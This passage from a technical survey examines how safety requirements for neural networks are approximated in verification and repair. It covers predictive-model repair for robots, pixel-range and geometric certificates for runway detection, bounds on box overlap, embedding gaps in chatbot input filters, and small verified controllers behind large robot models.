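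### Repair through a predictive model

All these methods need a condition that is linear in something the program can change. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) remove the need for linearity in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*. They train a second network to predict what the engineer cares about, such as a collision or the pressure on a foot. The repair program adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the prediction violates its limit, and it increases the penalty until all training samples pass. The limit can be any differentiable formula, and the program can change every layer.

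They first tested this on a simulated robot in a hospital. The predictor learned from three hours of random driving, and the results come from 200 test runs:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 68.7% | 98.1% |
| Moments at least 0.3 metres from any object | 74.4% | 97.8% |

Two reinforcement learning methods given a similar amount of simulation kept the distance about as well or slightly better (97.2% to 99.8%), but only 72% to 78% of their runs reached the goal.

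In the second test, the artificial ankle had to keep the pressure on the heel below 50 newtons per square centimetre. Limiting the ankle angle would have been a crude substitute. The measured pressure stayed below the limit when a healthy person walked on the device. In situations that were already safe, the repair raised the error in the ankle commands by 2% if the controller could read the pressure sensors and by 30% if it could not.

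The requirement is closer to the intended one, but the guarantee is weaker. When the program stops, the guarantee is only that the predictor forecasts no violation at the training samples. The predictor now stands in for the requirement, and a repair can exploit its mistakes as it can exploit the corner of a square. In the hospital, 2.2% of the test moments still broke the distance limit. When the predictor was less than 96% accurate, fewer than 90% of the runs reached the goal, although at least 94% of the moments remained safe.

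### Tests against the intended requirement

None of the robot, ankle and obstacle studies compares how often a repaired network meets a linearized requirement with how often it meets the intended one. The 2024 study comes closest, because Majd and colleagues measured real foot pressure and actual distances in the simulator as well as the predictions. But they had not linearized the requirement, so their results can't show what would have been lost by doing so. Lv and colleagues ran their repaired systems 200 times for each set of obstacles, and the results they tabulate include no failures, but they also had no linearized version to compare. Neither of the two studies that repaired the property 8 network tested it for near misses.

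An engineer can check the outputs against the original formula, starting with those the repair left on the edge of the linearized requirement. If one of them fails, as the corner of the square does, the engineer can tighten the linearized requirement and run the repair again.

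## Perception: replacing meaning with pixel ranges and label margins

An engineer can calculate the error when an octagon approximates a speed limit, but a perception requirement usually has no exact formula to compare an approximation with. Suppose an aircraft's vision system must recognize the runway in any weather in which the aircraft flies. Before a solver can check this, someone has to replace "any weather" with a set of images and "recognize" with a comparison of numbers. These replacements can change the requirement far more than straightening a curve does.

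### From weather to a box of pixels

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet in operation, such as every realistic image of a runway. The common substitute is a small region around each image in a collection. In most studies this region is a box, so each pixel may differ from the sample image by at most a fixed amount, ε. The requirement that the network give the right answer is usually replaced by a margin between scores, where the score for "runway" has to be higher than every other score.

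| Replacement | What it leaves out | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| "Any weather in which we fly" becomes a collection of images | Conditions that nobody photographed or simulated | Simulator artefacts and wrongly labelled images |
| The collection becomes a small range around every pixel | Fog, rain, glare, a slightly tilted camera | Noise patterns that no camera or weather produces |
| "Recognize" becomes "the score for 'runway' is highest" | Where the runway is, and which runway it is | A right answer based on the wrong part of the picture |

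An early study of image classifiers, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), assumes that the user can specify a region around an image in which every point has the same class. This is a safe assumption when the region allows each pixel to change only slightly, because people can't see any difference between the images in it. A smaller region makes the assumption more certain but contains less variation.

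*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) shows how small these pixel ranges can be. The researchers, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, trained a small network to draw a box around a runway during a landing approach. They tested it on synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather. Each image had 256 by 256 colour pixels, or 196,608 numbers. They could certify 97.2% of the images with ε = 0.0004, but only 27.8% with ε = 0.0008.

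An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness for each colour. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, ten times the smaller ε. The box around an image therefore contains no other image that such a file could store. Even the largest noise in the study, 0.002, is only half a level. (The network receives resized images, and averaging pixels can produce values between the levels, so the box may contain a few other images that could really occur.)

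A small movement of the camera, by contrast, takes the image far outside the box. If the edge of a white runway marking shifts by one pixel, the value of the pixel beside it might jump from 0.2 to 0.9, a change 1,750 times the smaller ε. A box large enough to allow such jumps everywhere would also contain pictures with no recognizable runway.

The pixel box leaves out some realistic images and includes some unrealistic ones. A proof over the box therefore does not establish the weather requirement, because most weather falls outside the box, and a counterexample does not by itself show a violation, because it may be a noise pattern that will never occur.

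### Brightness, rotation and generated images

Varying a few physical quantities instead of every pixel can bring the input set closer to the meaning of the requirement. Brightness is the easiest to vary, by adding the same number b to every pixel. Changing the contrast multiplies every pixel by 1 + c. For a fixed image x, the result (1 + c)x + b is linear in b and c, so an engineer can put this calculation in front of the network as an extra linear layer, without approximation. The verifier then has two inputs instead of 196,608.

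Cohen and colleagues treated brightness and contrast separately. They certified 94.4% of the images for a brightness change of 0.004, about the same share as for noise a tenth that size. They could certify a larger change in brightness than in noise because all the pixels have to change together. At 0.008, or two brightness levels, the share fell to 66.7%. This approach introduces the assumption that light affects the whole image equally. But low sun brightens part of a picture and can saturate the sensor, and dusk changes the image by many more than two levels.

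**Rotation is harder because each pixel follows a curve.** When the camera tilts by an angle θ, each pixel takes its value from a different point of the original scene, whose coordinates involve sines and cosines. Suppose two pixels, 100 pixels to the left and right of the image's centre, both have a brightness of 0.5, and the scene gets brighter towards the top by 0.1 per pixel. After a rotation by θ, their brightness values are roughly 0.5 + 10 sin θ and 0.5 − 10 sin θ. For angles up to 1 degree in either direction, each value lies between 0.325 and 0.675. A box that bounds each pixel separately allows both to be 0.675 at once, although their sum is always 1.

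The remedy is to bound each pixel above and below by a linear function of θ. Over this range, the sine differs from a straight line by less than one part in a million, so such bounds keep the sum within about 0.00002 of 1. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović et al., 2019) presents DeepG, a program that computes such bounds. It samples angles, fits a line as closely as possible to one side of the sampled values, then searches the angles between them for the largest error and shifts the line by that amount. DeepG can handle combinations of rotation, scaling and other changes, and it certified more complex ones than earlier methods could.

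The bounds get looser at sharp edges, where a pixel's value changes abruptly, but splitting the range of angles tightens them. The method assumes that rotating a flat picture is a good model of a tilting camera. This is reasonable when the camera rolls around its axis, but not when the viewpoint changes, because that reveals things the sample image does not contain.

**A generative model can define the images to check, in place of pixel ranges.** *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz et al., 2021) studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Katz and colleagues trained a generator network to turn the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few extra inputs for other variation, into plausible images. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with few inputs. They could then use existing tools to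 follow the aircraft over time, and they proved that it stays on the runway and moves towards the centre. Pixel ranges cannot support this kind of closed-loop proof because they do not connect the image to the aircraft's position.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues also measure how well the generated images cover real ones. If the generator cannot produce images of wet tarmac, the proof does not apply to wet tarmac. Even in familiar conditions, a real photograph will almost never exactly match a generated image, because the generator has only a few inputs and its images form a thin surface in the space of all images. To cover real photographs, the proof would have to include images near that surface, which brings back a small pixel box around every generated image.

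Another approach defines the set of inputs by the network's own activity. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) records which neurons in a late layer are active for each training image. A decision tree then finds activity patterns that occur only when the network correctly assigns a particular label, and a solver tries to prove that every input with the pattern gets that label. If the proof fails, the program narrows the region, eventually to the values of a single example.

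Unlike a pixel box, such a set can contain images that look quite different from one another. But it groups images that the network treats alike, and people may group them differently. In a test on handwritten digits, one pattern for the digit 2 matched 917 training images without an error. About 5% of the new images that matched it were not correctly classified as a 2.

### Which wrong answers matter

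The score margin treats all mistakes as equally bad. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, argue that this can make a requirement too strict or too permissive. Their example is a robot that reads road signs. Suppose the verifier finds that the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot prove that the robot will recognize a stop sign. But if the score for a speed-limit sign never exceeds 0.5, the answer will always be one of the two signs that call for caution.

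The researchers arrange the labels in a hierarchy and report the most specific level that the verifier can prove. In this example, the larger of the "stop" and "yield" scores must exceed all the others, a condition that standard tools can express with an "or". This guarantees that the network's actual answer is "stop" or "yield", whereas Qin and colleagues' limit on expected distance allowed a car to be labelled a cat.

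An analyst has to choose the groups, and a poor choice leads to false assurance. If stop and yield signs are grouped together, for example, a car that yields at a stop sign can still cause a crash. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy depends on the analyst's judgment and suggest a fallback, such as stopping at both kinds of sign. The weaker proof is then enough for safety, provided the car implements this fallback.

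### When the output is a box

A label is not enough for landing, because the aircraft must also locate the runway. Researchers usually judge a predicted box by its *intersection over union*, the area it shares with the true box divided by the area the two boxes cover together. The ratio is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap. A typical requirement is a ratio of at least 0.5. This requirement is nonlinear because calculating the areas involves multiplying side lengths, and the ratio divides one area by another.

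Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10, and the verifier has shown that each edge of the predicted box is at most 1 away from the correct position. The ratio falls whenever an edge moves away from the true one, in either direction, as long as the boxes overlap. Its minimum must therefore occur with every edge at one end of its range, which leaves 16 combinations to check:

- If all four edges move inwards, the predicted box measures 8 by 8, and the ratio is 64/100 = 0.64.
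- If all four move outwards, it measures 12 by 12, and the ratio is 100/144 = 0.69.
- If the whole box moves diagonally by 1 in each direction, the boxes share 81 units of area and cover 119 together, so the ratio is 0.68.

The other combinations give ratios between 0.64 and 0.69, so the worst case is 0.64 and the requirement holds. A verifier that bounds the two areas separately finds that the intersection is at least 64 and the union is at most 144, so it can prove only that the ratio is at least 64/144 = 0.44. This bound falls below the 0.5 threshold and triggers a false alarm, because no single box has both the smallest intersection and the largest union.

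Cohen and colleagues used both kinds of bound in their runway study. Their simpler method is even looser than the one above because it bounds the two boxes' areas and their intersection separately before computing the union. In the example, this gives a union of up to 100 + 144 − 64 = 180 and a ratio as low as 0.36. The table shows the share of runway images for which each method proved a ratio of at least 0.5.

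| Change to the image | Exact worst ratio | Separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.0004 | 97.2% | 25.0% |
| Noise, 0.0008 | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Brightness, 0.004 | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Brightness, 0.008 | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| Contrast, 0.01 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Contrast, 0.03 | 38.1% | 13.4% |

Both methods start from the same ranges for the edges, so the difference between the columns is entirely false alarms caused by how the ratio was bounded. For the smaller noise, these false alarms affect 72% of the images. The exact method adds almost no computing time, since finding the edge ranges takes much longer. Some images that the exact method could not certify may also be false alarms, because the edge ranges are themselves only bounds.

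Cohen and colleagues report using a small sample of 40 runway images, but the percentages for noise and brightness are consistent with 36 images and those for contrast with 97. The published formula for the separate bounds also adds the intersection where it should subtract it, which would lower 0.36 to 0.19. If the code does the same, the table exaggerates the benefit of the exact method. The published formula for the exact minimum can be read as comparing only two boxes, one with all coordinates at their lowest values and one with all at their highest. In the example, both are diagonal shifts with a ratio of 0.68, so code that followed this reading would miss the true minimum of 0.64 and could give false assurance. The accompanying text describes the search correctly.

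**A box can pass the ratio threshold and still be useless.** On approach, a runway looks like a trapezoid, with its far corners on the upper edge of the true box and its near corners on the lower edge. The 8 by 8 box passes the threshold but cuts off all four corners. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a later stage of such a system estimates the aircraft's position from the corners, and the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than three are visible.

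That paper therefore adds a second condition, that the predicted box must cover the whole true box. This condition is much easier for a solver because it consists of four linear inequalities, one for each edge. In the example, enlarging every predicted box by 1 on each side satisfies it. Each edge then lies between 0 and 2 outside the true one, so the box always covers the runway. The largest possible box measures 14 by 14, which still gives a ratio of 100/196 = 0.51. The system would pass both conditions, though the margin on the ratio has almost disappeared.

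### What a verified region of sentences contains

With images, every point in the box is a picture, even if no camera would produce it, but in the verification competition's chatbot benchmark, most points in a box correspond to no sentence. Sentences with different meanings can also have similar *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that the classifier receives in place of the text. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use the term *embedding gap* for the mismatch between a verified region and the sentences it is supposed to represent, and they tried to measure it.

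They studied two filters that could sit in front of a chatbot. One recognizes questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognizes medical questions. (The chatbot benchmark comes from this work.) The researchers generated rewordings of known sentences by adding typing errors, changing words or asking a language model to rephrase them. They then counted how many fell inside various regions. These are the results for the robot questions, with ERAN, a verifier that can return "unknown":

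| Regions | Rewordings inside | Regions verified |
|---|---|---|
| Small cubes around each sentence (radius 0.005) | 2.0% | 88.7% |
| Larger cubes (radius 0.05) | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| Boxes around rewordings of each sentence | 47.7% | 1.8% |
| One box around all the sentences | 50.9% | 0.0% |

The small cubes are easy to verify because they contain almost none of the rewordings, just 10 of 11,209 for the medical questions. Judged only by the share of regions verified, they would look like the best choice. The boxes in the third row have about the same volume as the larger cubes but contain more rewordings, so shape matters as well as size. Using a complete verifier raised the verified share of these boxes to 11.7%, and training the network on them raised it to 45.1%.

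In a second experiment with more varied rewordings, the best network's verified regions contained 22% of the rewordings of robot questions and 71% of those of medical questions. This test was easy because the researchers produced the regions and the test sentences from the same original sentences with the same methods. Their description doesn't make clear whether they also used the same rewordings for both. The percentages are close to the shares of regions verified, 22% for robot questions and 73% for medical questions, as one would expect if each region simply contained the rewordings of its own sentence. It is unknown how many questions from real users would fall inside the verified regions.

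**The regions can also contain sentences that do not belong there.** Casadio and colleagues checked whether the regions for robot questions contained rewordings of sentences that do not ask about a robot. At most 3 of 3,400 regions did, or 0.09%, and none of the medical regions contained misplaced sentences. The count appears to cover only verified regions, and about 744 of the 3,400 were verified in that case, so the rate among verified regions is closer to 0.4%. The true rates could be higher because the search covered only sentences in the data.

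The human ratings are less reassuring. Two people judged 290 rewordings. Of the robot questions that a language model had rephrased, one rater found that 20% no longer deserved their original label, and the other found 24%. The researchers drew the boxes around these rewordings, so the mislabeled ones are inside the region, but the 0.09% excludes them because they are still counted as robot questions. Each box contained up to five of these rewordings. If a fifth of them were wrong, independently of one another, about two thirds of the boxes with five would contain at least one wrong rewording.

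This is a rough estimate. The two raters each saw only 50 of these rewordings and often disagreed about which ones had changed, and some of the original questions are ambiguous. The researchers also discarded a third of the rewordings because their embeddings were too far from those of the original questions. That probably removed some of the bad ones, but the filter relies on the same embedding whose accuracy is in doubt.

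Under the direction rule, extra inputs can at worst cause a false alarm, but here the requirement gives every input in the region the same label. A successful proof therefore guarantees that the network mislabels any sentence in the region that does not belong there. For the robot filter this does little harm, since the chatbot only mentions unnecessarily that it is a machine. If the regions represented harmless requests, the proof would guarantee that any dangerous request inside one of them gets through.

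### Whether robustness certificates are worth having

Pixel-range certificates test stability under small changes, which Cohen and colleagues call a minimal requirement for any confidence in a detector. If an invisible change can make a system lose the runway in clear weather, there is little reason to trust it in fog. The check needs only a sample image and a number for the size of the change, so engineers can run it even when nobody can describe the weather mathematically. It can also show where a network is weak. For one image from a simulated approach, a brightness change of half a level lowered the guaranteed ratio to 0.34, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that the network is unstable when the aircraft is too far away. Since 0.34 is only a lower bound, an engineer would still have to find an actual failure.

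The best evidence that robustness has practical value comes from training. When Casadio and colleagues trained the robot filter to resist changes within the boxes around its rewordings, it recognized 95% of reworded questions from the test set, up from 72%. It also produced more false positives, and precision (the share of flagged sentences that were robot questions) fell from 95% to 81%. For the medical filter, recognition rose from 90% to 95% and precision fell from 95% to 92%. These gains were measured on actual sentences rather than points in a box, but they come from the training, so the filters would have them even if nobody ran a verifier.

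Critics can point out that the guarantees cover very little noise. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with published ones for a network that locates points on the runway, as the second stage of a landing system would. For every image to pass both stages, the noise could be at most 0.00000001, about 400,000 times smaller than one brightness level. A system can also fail a robustness test without being dangerous. The drone networks that Irfan and colleagues studied gave unexpected advice in places but provably kept the aircraft apart.

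Another objection is that the approach does not scale. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) reports that existing verifiers handle only networks far smaller than the large pretrained models that increasingly control robots. In the paper's design, a small network chooses the action without receiving any pixels. A large model interprets the camera image and the instructions and passes the small network a short list of numbers. The small network has two layers of 32 neurons and also receives direct measurements, such as distances from a laser scanner.

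The safety requirement concerns only these measurements. For example, if an obstacle is close in front, the robot must not drive forward. The verifier must show that this holds for every list of numbers the large model could send, so the proof remains valid even if that model misreads the image completely. Some parts of the input range fail this test, so a separate program checks the robot's actions there and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations in three simulated settings, and transferred one of the controllers to a physical robot without retraining it.

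This expresses the requirement in quantities with units again, so the earlier questions about direction and error apply here too. It also assumes that the sensor detects whatever the robot might hit. The indoor robot has 11 laser beams covering 180 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 18 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of about 30 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre, wide enough for a chair leg to fit between them. The guarantee is also statistical, because the verifier certifies a region when, with high probability, only a small share of its inputs can be unsafe.

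For collision avoidance, this guarantee is more useful than stability under invisible noise. But it would not replace image verification for every task, because a laser scanner that measures the distance to the ground cannot read the markings that distinguish a runway from a taxiway. If that information comes only from the camera, someone still has to decide which images the proof should cover.
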